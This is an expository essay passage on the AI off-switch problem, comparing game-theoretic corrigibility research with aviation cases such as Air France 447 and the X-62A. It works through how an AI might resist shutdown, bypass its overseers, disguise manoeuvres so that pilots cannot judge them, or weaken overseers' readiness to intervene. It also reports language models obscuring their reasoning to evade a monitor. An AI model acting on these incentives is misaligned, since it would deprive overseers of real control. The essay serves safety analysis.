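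Designers could try to guard against this by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, but the designers program in 0.8 and 0.2. The robot now waits for a pilot who errs 10 percent of the time, which earns it 8.88 on average instead of the 9.6 it would have earned by acting. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty to make it wait reduced that value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Designers of complex systems would therefore sacrifice more value to give the robot the same incentive to wait.

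### Mistakes in the robot's starting assumptions

So far, the robot's probabilities have been sensible ones. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when programmers get them wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a human's objective from her behaviour.)

Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the gamble has and can recommend an action. In 90 percent of cases, the robot calculates these payoffs correctly. In the other 10 percent, its code contains a sign error, and it calculates that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54. Since both are more than 1, it takes the gamble whatever she recommends. Half of these gambles lose her 50, which reduces the expected value of the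 game by 2.5. She can't gain more than 2 in any case, so her expected payoff is negative however well she plays.

Giving the robot the option of shutting down when she asks does not help. The faulty robot assigns 0 to shutting down and at least 2 to continuing, so it continues. Her instruction is evidence about which payoff is the true one, but the robot would prefer the gamble under either, so the evidence does not change its choice.

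A robot with the original manoeuvre can fail in the same way without a sign error. Suppose it should assign a probability of 0.2 to the manoeuvre being worth −30, but its designers thought this almost impossible and set the probability at 1 in 10,000. The pilot errs only once in 100 flights, yet when she objects, the robot's estimate rises only to about 1 percent. The manoeuvre still looks very good, so the robot concludes she has made a rare mistake.

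Designers could respond by giving the robot a broader range of possibilities, but people often need a shutdown button because of something the designers did not think of. According to Carey, a robot made safe in this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is not practical. Any shortcuts that make it practical would also have to be free of serious errors.

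Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down whenever the human tells it to. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot chooses the gamble. This earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. The rule needs only one small module to be correct, and programmers can check that module much more easily than a complete set of beliefs about human values.

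A hard-coded stop no longer helps if the faulty robot can find a path that avoids the point where the shutdown order would reach it. Carey tries to remove the incentive for this detour by rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gains nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have earned by continuing, it accepts shutdown when the detour would slightly reduce its earnings, but takes the detour when that would slightly increase them, perhaps by letting it reuse the button's parts for something else. This is a serious limitation for a capable robot, but the argument supports a hard-coded stop wherever designers can rule out the detour.

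### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows exactly how good the action is. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. They keep the other favourable assumptions: the human is rational, both players have the same goal and correct probabilities, and the machine can ask the human without penalty.

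In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files on the human's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code suits only version 1.0 (legacy code) or only version 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
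| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human can't tell from the question which code it has. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to 7/4. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

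If the human knows everything the assistant knows, she can always make the decision, as in the original game. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can lead the assistant to ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to act alone on one of the two types of code and ask about the other. Her extra knowledge lets them avoid the single worst outcome and run the code in every other case, but only if she can work out from the assistant's question which code it has.

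One remedy is for the assistant to tell her what it knows. Garber and colleagues show that if it can report everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, slightly expanding that set can make it defer less.

Bypassing the human does no harm in these examples, because she and the machine share a goal and bypassing her serves it better. But she can't tell from the outside whether a machine is acting on better information or on a sign error like Carey's, because in both cases it goes ahead without asking. Garber and colleagues point out that the shutdown problem is most worrying for very powerful systems, which might have a lot of information that people lack.

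### When the robot has learned all it can

In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. If the robot could also learn this from other sources, it may do better by disabling the switch, learning from those sources, and then deciding for itself.

Suppose the robot in the manoeuvre example can disable its switch and study the pilot's past flights. This would reveal for certain whether the manoeuvre is worth +10 or −30, but would reduce the value of the plan by 1, leaving 8 − 1 = 7. Waiting for a pilot who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 6.6, so the robot disables the switch. Once it has finished learning, its objective is settled, and waiting can never again be better than acting.

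This is the problem of fully updated deference, stated most fully in the article of that name on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. In Arbital's example, an AI gives equal probability to three possible utility functions and assumes that people know which one is correct. It starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button and infers that the correct function is the second or the third. If no single outcome is good according to both, the AI may do well to shut down and let people pursue the correct one, even if they are less capable than it is. But it could do better by avoiding shutdown, finding out which function is correct, and pursuing that one itself. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

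According to Arbital, giving the AI uncertainty that it can never resolve would also remove its reason to defer. The AI has a reason to prefer people's choice to its own only if their actions are evidence about the correct utility function, and in that case it can learn by observing them. If nothing it could observe would be evidence, it averages over the possible utility functions and acts as if the average were a settled objective. In the manoeuvre example, it would act on the expected value of 2.

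The obvious reply is that a robot no longer needs supervision once it has correctly learned what people want. In the manoeuvre example, it would carry out only the manoeuvres the pilot wants, and more reliably than she could. Arbital accepts a similar claim, that designers could simply let the AI learn if they knew how to choose a starting uncertainty that reliably leads to the right values. The objection therefore matters when the AI learns the wrong values.

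Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Russell's group at Berkeley, gives a simple example. An AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't sure what that colour is. It is uncertain about what people want, so it could have a reason to ask them about the colour. But if they object to the paperclips themselves, it has no way to represent the objection, except perhaps as a sign that it has chosen the wrong colour.

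In this form, the objection extends Carey's argument to a robot that keeps learning. It doesn't refute either theorem, and a robot may have good reason to keep people in charge for a long time while it learns from them. But the robot's uncertainty protects people least when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when they most need the switch. A shutdown mechanism meant to guard against badly specified values cannot rely on an incentive that works only if the values are specified well enough to learn from.

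### Robots that do not want the answer

The first theorem resembles a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that a robot might not meet Good's conditions, and that even if it does, it might misunderstand the human.

Good's decision-maker maximises expected utility, but designers might prefer a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case. Such a robot can have a reason to avoid information, because information is sometimes misleading. An extreme example is a robot that considers only the worst possible outcome of each move. In the manoeuvre case, the worst outcome is −30 if the robot acts and 0 if it switches itself off. Waiting for the pilot also has a worst outcome of −30 if she might mistakenly allow a bad manoeuvre,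 so the robot switches itself off without consulting her. This caution is harmless here, but if switching off in flight could lead to something worse than −30, the robot would act without asking, because she might switch it off at the wrong moment.

Good's decision-maker must also be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Neth doubts that a robot could be certain of this, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. A robot that gives even a small probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in at least one situation. Deference therefore isn't guaranteed, but refusals could still be rare, because the situations that call for them may be very unusual.

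Misunderstanding is the more practical problem. Neth uses an example from Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. On average, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If Rob sometimes mishears "yes" as "no" or the reverse, the calculation is the same as for a pilot who makes mistakes. An error rate of just over 1 percent makes booking without asking the better choice, even though Alice always knows what she wants and says so.

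Neth assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system follows a decision rule such as maximising expected utility, but notes that nothing in current designs obviously corresponds to such a rule. This limits how far both the theorems and the objections to them apply to current systems. A language model may comply with a stop request, or ignore it, for reasons unrelated to the value of information.

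### The game as a problem in machine learning

In the original game, the robot's beliefs about the human are simply given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the robot learn them from data. The human first sends a message containing her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses a statistical model to estimate her utility function from these choices, and then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep to the old one or ask her. Their main result agrees with the earlier theorems:

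| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She always chooses well | Asking is as good as any other move | Asking is best |
| She sometimes errs | Asking is never best | It depends on her errors and the robot's uncertainty |

They also consider a small penalty for each message. A robot that is certain of the human's utility then never asks, even if she always chooses well. For the manoeuvre, waiting for a perfect pilot is worthwhile if the penalty is below 6, but at 99 percent confidence the limit is 0.3. In flight, the penalty could be the few seconds the pilot takes to understand the question. They conclude that people who want to keep the off switch should not penalise the robot for asking.

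In 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 choices containing random errors and estimated the human's utility by one of four methods. Three methods tracked the uncertainty in their estimates and produced broadly similar decisions. The fourth kept only the most probable utility function, and with it the robot never asked. The theorem already implies this, so the simulations illustrate the result more than they test it.

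Benavoli and colleagues take this as a reason not to build such systems from neural networks that give no measure of their own uncertainty, because the systems could disable their off switches. The warning depends on treating every decision not to ask as an attempt to disable the switch. A recommendation program that never asks has not necessarily disabled anything, and may not be able to. The advice is sound for systems that can bypass people, but the measure of uncertainty also has to be accurate and cover the right possibilities.

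In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rely somewhat less on uncertainty. They propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. With ordinary utilities, a penalty of 1,000 for ignoring the pilot would deter the robot from a manoeuvre worth 10 but not from one worth 2,000. With lexical priority, the robot would stop however large the benefit, even if it were certain that the pilot was wrong. Benavoli and colleagues admit that such a ranking is hard to learn from data about people's preferences, so designers would still need a reliable way to put it into the machine.

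### An autopilot beside the model

A conventional autopilot holding 10,000 feet has a fixed objective. A pilot may have entered the wrong altitude, but the autopilot has no probabilities for what the crew want. In the game, a robot like this gains nothing by waiting, and it would do slightly better by bypassing the pilots, since they sometimes press the disconnect by mistake. The autopilot still releases the controls whenever the disconnect works because of how engineers connected the button to the servos, not because it is uncertain about its objective.

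The autopilot doesn't learn from the disconnect either. If a pilot disconnects it while it is holding 10,000 feet and later re-engages it with the same target, it returns to 10,000 feet. A pilot who wants something else has to enter a new target, which replaces the objective rather than providing evidence about it. Some autopilots disconnect themselves when their sensors disagree, as happened on Qantas flight 72, but the trigger is unreliable data about the aircraft's state, not uncertainty about what the crew wants.

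To defer in the way the game describes, an autopilot would need probabilities for what the crew want and an estimate of how often they make mistakes. At Nagoya, it would have had to weigh the go-around lever, which indicated that the crew wanted to climb, against the push on the control wheel, which indicated that they wanted to descend. The crew had triggered the lever by mistake, but pilots rarely do that. A system that took the lever as near-certain evidence of a go-around would have yielded to the push only if it assigned an even lower probability to a mistaken push.

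A disconnect button turns the autopilot off without the autopilot evaluating any of this. The button works even when the pilot presses it by mistake, a shutdown that the robot in the game might prevent. It also works when the pilot is right but all the autopilot's computations indicate that she is wrong.

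## The off-switch game with a switch the machine cannot disable

In the off-switch game, the robot needs a reason to leave its switch working, but an autopilot doesn't, because it cannot affect the disconnect button. If the robot had the same kind of switch, it could no longer act without the human, so it could only propose its plan and wait, or switch itself off.

### Waiting without a reason to defer

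Switching off is worth 0, so this robot waits whenever the expected value of waiting, E[π(U) × U], is positive. It doesn't have to be uncertain about what the human wants. If it is sure that its plan is good and there is any chance that she will allow it, waiting is better than switching off.

In the earlier example, a short cut through rough air was worth +10 to the pilot with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. The robot waits for her if her error rate is below these limits:

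| Robot's belief about the manoeuvre | Limit if it can act alone | Limit if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent chance of +10 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 99 percent chance of +10 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Certain of +10 | 0 | 1 |

More confidence in its plan makes the robot less willing to wait when it can act alone, but more willing when it can't, because its only alternative then is to abandon a plan it expects to be good.

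The robot can have reason to wait even if it believes the human's decision is meaningless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that treats the human as a random event that lets the plan go ahead with probability p, regardless of the plan's value U. Waiting is then worth p × U, which is never better than the best of acting and switching off. Without the option to act, waiting is the best move whenever U and p are both positive.

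In this narrow game, physical enforcement replaces deference. It also works on a robot with badly wrong beliefs. The robot with Carey's sign error, for example, could propose its ruinous gamble but could not take it.

The switch lowers the payoff if the human often errs or lacks information. In the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, having to ask about all its code would reduce the assistant's payoff from 7/4 to 1. It could raise this to 5/4 by discarding legacy code and asking only about modern code, because the human could then infer the type from being asked. If the assistant could tell her the type, it could ask every time and earn 2, which is more than it earns when it can act without asking.

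### Bypassing a switch without touching it

A robot that cannot disable its switch can still "act", which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define as any move that bypasses human oversight, such as disabling the switch. They define "wait" as telling the human what the robot would like to do, then holding off until she responds. A hard-wired switch guarantees only that a press will work, not that she will know about the plan, understand it or have time to respond.

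In the "act" row of the game's payoff table, the pilot's decision makes no difference because the payoff is U either way. A manoeuvre that finishes before she can press the button has the same payoffs. Waiting for her can also add no value when she has time to stop a manoeuvre but cannot judge it. If she never stops it, π(U) is 1 for every U, so waiting has an expected value of E[U], the same as acting alone.

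*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows how a machine prevented from avoiding shutdown in one way can avoid it in another. The example resembles an environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning programs. In that environment, a program has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted when it enters a certain square, unless it has first stepped on a button that disables interruptions. In Hudson's version, the program must cross such a square to reach its target, and it can also refuse requests to shut down. By default, it goes straight to the target and refuses any request, but if designers forbid refusals, it detours to the button so that no request arrives.

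Designers could forbid both in a world this small. Hudson argues that they can't do this in general, because the ways to prevent a stop signal may be too numerous to list, and a machine may find one that people missed. An autopilot's wiring stops it from refusing the signal or disabling the button, but doesn't ensure that the pilot will have a reason to press the button.

### Two ways to fly the same manoeuvre

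In another invented example, suppose an autopilot can fly the short cut in two ways. In the first, it shows the whole route and turns gradually, so the pilot can tell whether the route suits her sick passenger. She stops it in the 20 percent of cases where the short cut would be bad. In the second, it makes small heading changes that look like ordinary course-keeping, so she can't tell that a short cut is under way and never stops it. The disconnect button works throughout both, and the autopilot cannot interfere with it.

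One agent has the correct probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. Another is certain that the manoeuvre is worth +10, but has learned from experience that the pilot stops it 20 percent of the time when she can judge it. They value the two forms as follows:

| | Pilot can judge it | Pilot cannot judge it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain agent | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | Judgeable form |
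| Certain agent | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 10 | Unjudgeable form |

Both agents value the judgeable form at 8, but for different reasons. The uncertain agent expects the pilot to stop the manoeuvres that would have lost her 30, while the certain agent expects her to stop one good manoeuvre in five. If the probabilities are in fact 0.8 and 0.2, the certain agent's choice gives the pilot an average of 2 instead of 8.

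The differences are also the largest losses each agent would accept to get the outcome it prefers. The uncertain agent would accept a loss of up to 6 to have the pilot judge its plan. This limit equals its incentive to wait in the original game. The certain agent would accept a loss of up to 2 to avoid her judgement, for instance by flying a slightly longer route.

Hard-wiring removes one action, disabling the switch, without changing the values of the others, while uncertainty leaves every action available but changes which ones the agent prefers. As before, even an uncertain agent prefers to avoid the pilot's judgement if it is confident enough and the pilot sometimes errs.

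### A veto that people keep but never use

Clark generalizes this argument by dividing people's power to stop a machine into capacity, meaning that the switch exists and somebody can use it, and propensity, meaning how likely they are to use it. Hard-wiring protects capacity, but a machine with a settled objective would still do better if propensity fell. In the extreme case, people would keep a working switch that they never used.

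In Clark's notation, the machine's expected loss from interventions is d = v × L, where v is the probability of an intervention and L is the loss if one happens. For the certain agent, v is 0.2 and L is 10, so d is 2, which is the difference between its two forms of the manoeuvre.

A machine with this incentive may still not try to influence people, because the attempt can fail or backfire. Clark's formula for the net gain from trying is qΔ − c − p(d′ − d), where q is the chance of success, Δ is the part of d that success recovers, c is the loss from the attempt itself, p is the chance of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, and d′ is the loss from that intervention.

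Suppose the disguised manoeuvre works 90 percent of the time and recovers 1.8 when it does, while the disguise itself always loses the agent 0.1. There is also a 5 percent chance that the pilot notices and disconnects the autopilot, at a loss of 8. The net gain is 1.62 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.12, so the agent benefits from the disguise. If the pilot notices 20 percent of the time and the disguise works 80 percent of the time, the result is 1.44 − 0.1 − 1.6 = −0.26, and the agent does better by flying the manoeuvre openly. Better displays or an independent monitor could therefore deter the agent without changing its objective.

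Clark's main condition is that the machine doesn't expect interventions to teach it anything about its objective or to catch mistakes it would otherwise make. This is stronger than being certain about the objective. An agent might be sure that the pilot wants the short cut but think there is a 20 percent chance that it has misread the weather radar. If she would notice the mistake and acting on it would lose 30, the agent would value the plan at 8 if she judges it and 2 if she doesn't, so it would prefer her to judge it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly write in a footnote that a robot that knows exactly what a human wants may still need an off switch, because the human may know something about the world that the robot doesn't.

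A goal of human welfare may also give the veto some protection, since manipulating people harms them. Clark argues that this protection can be very weak if the goal adds up welfare across a large population and counts only the harm to the people the machine manipulates. Clark estimates, very roughly, that 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people hold the veto over frontier AI systems. Even if manipulation destroyed all their welfare, total welfare would fall by about 2.5 parts per million. If the machine expected a larger gain from manipulating them, the harm to its overseers would not deter it.

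This result depends on several assumptions that Clark states. One is that the good the machine could achieve is comparable to the entire population's welfare. The result fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright or counts the loss of effective control as a harm to everybody. It is also weaker for smaller groups. With 200 overseers among 10,000 people, for example, the harm could outweigh a gain of up to 2 percent of the goal. The argument is best read as a warning about one way of writing a welfare goal, especially since it comes from a preprint. Clark revised the preprint through 45 rounds of criticism by language models, but says this is no substitute for peer review.

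The distinction between capacity (whether the override exists) and propensity (how ready people are to use it) is easy to miss. Clark gave eight AI models the premises of the argument and asked what followed. In a pilot run, the premises described the override as outside the machine's control, and three models concluded that the machine had nothing to act on. When Clark separated the two, none of the 79 answers rejected the incentive for that reason, and six of the eight models derived the full argument in most of their answers. A language model scored the answers, and the experiment tested whether models could follow the argument, not whether they would act on it.

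A fall in propensity is not always bad, because pilots also stop fewer manoeuvres when an autopilot gets better. A count of disconnects can't be used to tell whether the autopilot has improved or is disguising its manoeuvres. Clark's test is to imagine that the people in charge can see accurately what the machine is doing, and ask whether it would still gain as much from its choice. If the pilot's display always showed the full route, she would stop the certain agent's disguised manoeuvre as often as the open one. The disguised manoeuvre's value to the agent would then fall from 10 to 8, because its whole advantage came from what she couldn't see.

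### Ranking the switch above the task

Uncertainty isn't the only way to change which plans a machine prefers. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving it five objectives in order of importance:

1. Wait for the human instead of acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that remove future options.
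5. Do the task.

The machine weights its scores on the five objectives and adds them up. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to wait. For example, if the task's value lies between −30 and 30, weights of 123, 63, 62, 61 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 and acting alone scores −1, so waiting is worth 246 points more than acting alone. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can change the total by at most 245, so the machine waits even when it is certain about its manoeuvre. Nayebi proves that this holds for a single decision, however often the human errs and whatever each side knows.

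The ranking deals with a manoeuvre that finishes before the pilot can respond, because that counts as acting alone. It works less well when she has time to respond but can't judge the plan. Under Nayebi's definition, the machine is truthful if everything it says is true, so it gets a full score for saying nothing. The certain agent could ask for permission, leave the switch alone, say nothing false and still choose the form that she can't judge. The first four objectives don't distinguish between the two forms, so the choice depends on the task, which is better served by the form that she never stops.

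Nayebi also proves that a machine can meet the shutdown requirements and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a net benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant human, who stops the machine whenever stopping looks better given what she can observe. If a vigilant pilot knows that 20 percent of the manoeuvres she can't judge are bad, she allows them all and gains 2 on average. This satisfies the guarantee, which is only that she does no worse than with the machine off. If 40 percent were bad, she would lose 6 on average by allowing them, so she would have to refuse them all.

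For longer tasks, Nayebi adds a meter of how much control people have lost, and forbids actions expected to raise it more than doing nothing would. In principle, this covers the gradual erosion that Clark describes. But designers have to set the risk of each action, so the meter would register the disguised manoeuvre only if they had already recognised it as a threat to control.

Hudson tries to avoid the need for such a list. He gives the machine the ability to refuse a stop without penalty, and a goal that scores each plan by how well it would go if the machine did refuse, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose disguising the manoeuvre lowers the certain agent's payoff by 0.5. Normally, the agent values the open form at 8 and the disguised one at 9.5. Under Hudson's scoring, the open form is worth 10 plus the bonus and the disguised one 9.5 plus the bonus, so the agent flies openly and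 accepts a stop. Disguise no longer helps because the score excludes the effect of being stopped. If disguise doesn't lower the payoff, however, the two forms tie. Hudson acknowledges this gap and recommends ensuring that any interference with the stop signal lowers the payoff at least slightly.

Hudson also tried the idea on language models by changing only their prompts, and reports that this drastically reduced how often they obscured their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. Obscuring their reasoning made the models harder to judge, so it is a closer parallel to the disguised manoeuvre than an attack on a switch would be. But an aircraft's hard-wired button would never let the machine refuse a stop, so an autopilot scored this way would have to predict an outcome it could not observe.

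A machine may also learn from rewards when to ask a human and when to act alone. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), it learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is safe. The off-switch game is a special case in which the human always checks when the machine asks, and either approves the action or switches the machine off. The incentive to ask comes from the rewards rather than from uncertainty about the objective, so it is only as good as those rewards. If nobody notices that a disguised manoeuvre made the passenger ill, training could record it as a success.

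### A controller with no choice of plans

A defender of the disconnect button can answer that none of this applies to a narrow flight controller. An autopilot holding altitude doesn't compare two ways of flying the same manoeuvre, predict which one the pilot will stop, or choose how much to tell her. Clark's argument excludes such a controller because it doesn't cover a machine that plans only for the next moment, or one whose objective doesn't depend on its continuing to run.

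The reply is correct, so a conventional autopilot needs neither uncertainty about its objective nor Nayebi's ranking to make its button safe. Pilots still cannot always tell what a narrow system is doing. The crew of Lion Air 610 had great difficulty recognising what MCAS was doing to the stabiliser, although their confusion served no objective of the system. Better displays and tighter limits on the controls can address that problem, because the system does not search for ways around them.

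However, the reply depends on the controller being narrow, so it would not apply to every machine with the same button. A route planner that learned from pilots accepting or rejecting its proposals could come to favour routes that looked ordinary, even if it had no access to any switch. Engineers would need to know whether the planner can reach the same result in ways that pilots find easier or harder to judge, and whether its objective or training gives it a lower score when pilots stop it. If both are true, the button still works, but the planner has an incentive to avoid giving pilots a reason to press it.

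## What takes over after the cutoff

What a machine does after a cutoff depends on its fallback, which can be a pilot, a simpler controller or a safe resting state. A warehouse arm can rest wherever its brakes hold it. An aircraft in flight has no safe resting state, so disconnecting the autopilot only transfers control to someone or something else.

Giving "off" a value of zero, as the off-switch game does, does not affect the theorem, because U can simply measure how much better an action is than being off. But it hides how much the robot's incentive to wait depends on the fallback. Suppose again that a short cut through rough air is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, so that acting at once is worth 2. The pilot should now stop the manoeuvre only if the fallback is better:

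| Value of the fallback | Value of waiting for a perfect pilot | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.43 |
| −10 | 6 | 0.20 |
| −20 | 4 | 0.08 |
| −30 | 2 | 0 |

If the fallback is worth −20 rather than 0, correctly pressing the disconnect saves 10 instead of 30, and pressing it by mistake loses 30 instead of 10. The pilot also has to judge how well she would fly without the autopilot, as well as whether the manoeuvre is good.

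### Air France 447

On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected as designed and the crew lost control of a flyable aircraft. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the final report by the BEA, the French investigator. The measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls" and raised the nose.

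| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display is correct again; the aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins; the co-pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; within seconds the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
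| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The co-pilot took the controls at once, so a test of reaction time like the FAA's would not have revealed the problem. Forty-four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, he had the roll under control, the nose was about 6 degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack was below 5 degrees. Then the stall warning began and he pulled back again. The stabiliser, which the flight control computers trim automatically, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

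The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, but the stall warning made this harder to recognise. It stopped after 54 seconds because the airspeed measurements were invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. The BEA concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall and did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The captain had practised that situation in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but he was out of the cockpit for the first minute and a half.

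When the autopilot disconnected, the flight control computers also switched from their normal mode to alternate law, which lacks some of the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilots therefore had to fly by hand at high altitude, and their inputs could now stall the aircraft.

Eric Geiselman and three colleagues, who combined experience as pilots, instructors and human factors researchers, blamed the design of the handover. According to *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), they compared a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up his hands and blurting "Your Plane!" to the co-pilot. They wanted the warning to come before the autopilot disengages and the receiving pilot to acknowledge taking control, as pilots do when they hand control to each other.

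An earlier warning would help when a problem develops slowly. To give one on Air France 447, the autopilot would have had to keep flying for a few seconds with measurements that had already failed, perhaps by holding a fixed attitude and thrust. Acknowledging the handover would not have been enough either, since the co-pilot did announce that he had the controls. He needed to know what had failed and which pitch and thrust would keep the aircraft safe without a reliable airspeed.

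### Aircraft that need their computers

If a gust raises the nose of a conventional aircraft, the tail tends to push it back down. On an aerodynamically unstable aircraft, such as the F-16 fighter at subsonic speeds, the disturbance tends to grow. Designers accept the instability because it makes the aircraft more agile, and they rely on flight control computers to correct each disturbance before it becomes large.

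A pilot could not do the flight control computers' work. A half-degree disturbance that doubled every half second (an invented figure) would reach 8 degrees in two seconds, while the FAA's tests allow four seconds for recognising and responding to an autopilot failure in cruise. An F-16 pilot can turn off the autopilot, but nobody could fly the aircraft with all its flight control computers off.

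Engineers therefore duplicate these computers. Several channels calculate the same command, and if one disagrees with the rest, the system ignores it. This guards against a broken channel but not against a mistake that all the channels share. An outside cutoff can remove the autopilot, or any more ambitious program that commands such an aircraft, but the computers that stabilise the aircraft have to keep working, which is a good reason to keep them simple enough to verify.

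### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to fly like other aircraft. In December 2022, it began flying with controllers trained by machine learning. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, reported that the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had flown different algorithms on it, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong.

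The aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, including simulated dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), two pilots in the cockpit monitored the systems and switched between learned agents, but never had to take over. Officials would not disclose how often the agents won.

The US Air Force had previously prohibited machine learning in this role because of the high risk and lack of independent control, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the dogfights took place. On the X-62A, the safety pilots could disengage the learned agent independently of it. They never needed to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

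The aircraft could also disconnect an experimental controller without a pilot's decision. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes automatic safety trips that turn the controller off if the aircraft leaves a restricted part of its operating range. The aircraft then flies like an ordinary F-16 again. The fallback is both the safety pilot, who has room to recover because the range is restricted, and the flight control computers, which keep the unstable aircraft manageable.

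The flights are encouraging evidence that a cutoff can make it reasonable to test a controller that nobody has fully verified. But the pilots' unused switch does not indicate how often the automatic trips intervened. The conditions also favoured the fallback, because the pilots were there to watch the agent and, unlike an airline crew several hours into a night flight, expected that they might have to take over.

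The flights are much weaker evidence about shutdown incentives. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A by commanding engine power, roll rate and load factor (the g-force from a turn or pull-up). A controller limited to such commands has no direct way to disable a switch, whatever its training rewarded.

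### A simple controller behind a complex one

Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary testing might take hundreds of billions of hours to establish that a learned controller is safe. Their alternative is runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the running system and intervenes before it breaks a safety limit.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller normally flies the aircraft. If a monitor detects an approaching safety violation, a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, so the safety argument does not depend on understanding the complex controller.

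In an automatic ground collision avoidance system, the human pilot is the unverified controller and a computer is the fallback. When the system predicts that a fighter will hit the ground, it cuts off the pilot's commands, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It doesn't wait for the pilot to decide, because the pilot may be disoriented or unconscious from high g-forces.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit, because an aircraft can be within its limits and already unable to stay there. For example, at 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, a level turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary 2 kilometres away can no longer stay inside it by turning at that bank. The monitor therefore predicts what would happen if the backup took over now, and intervenes while the predicted outcome is still acceptable.

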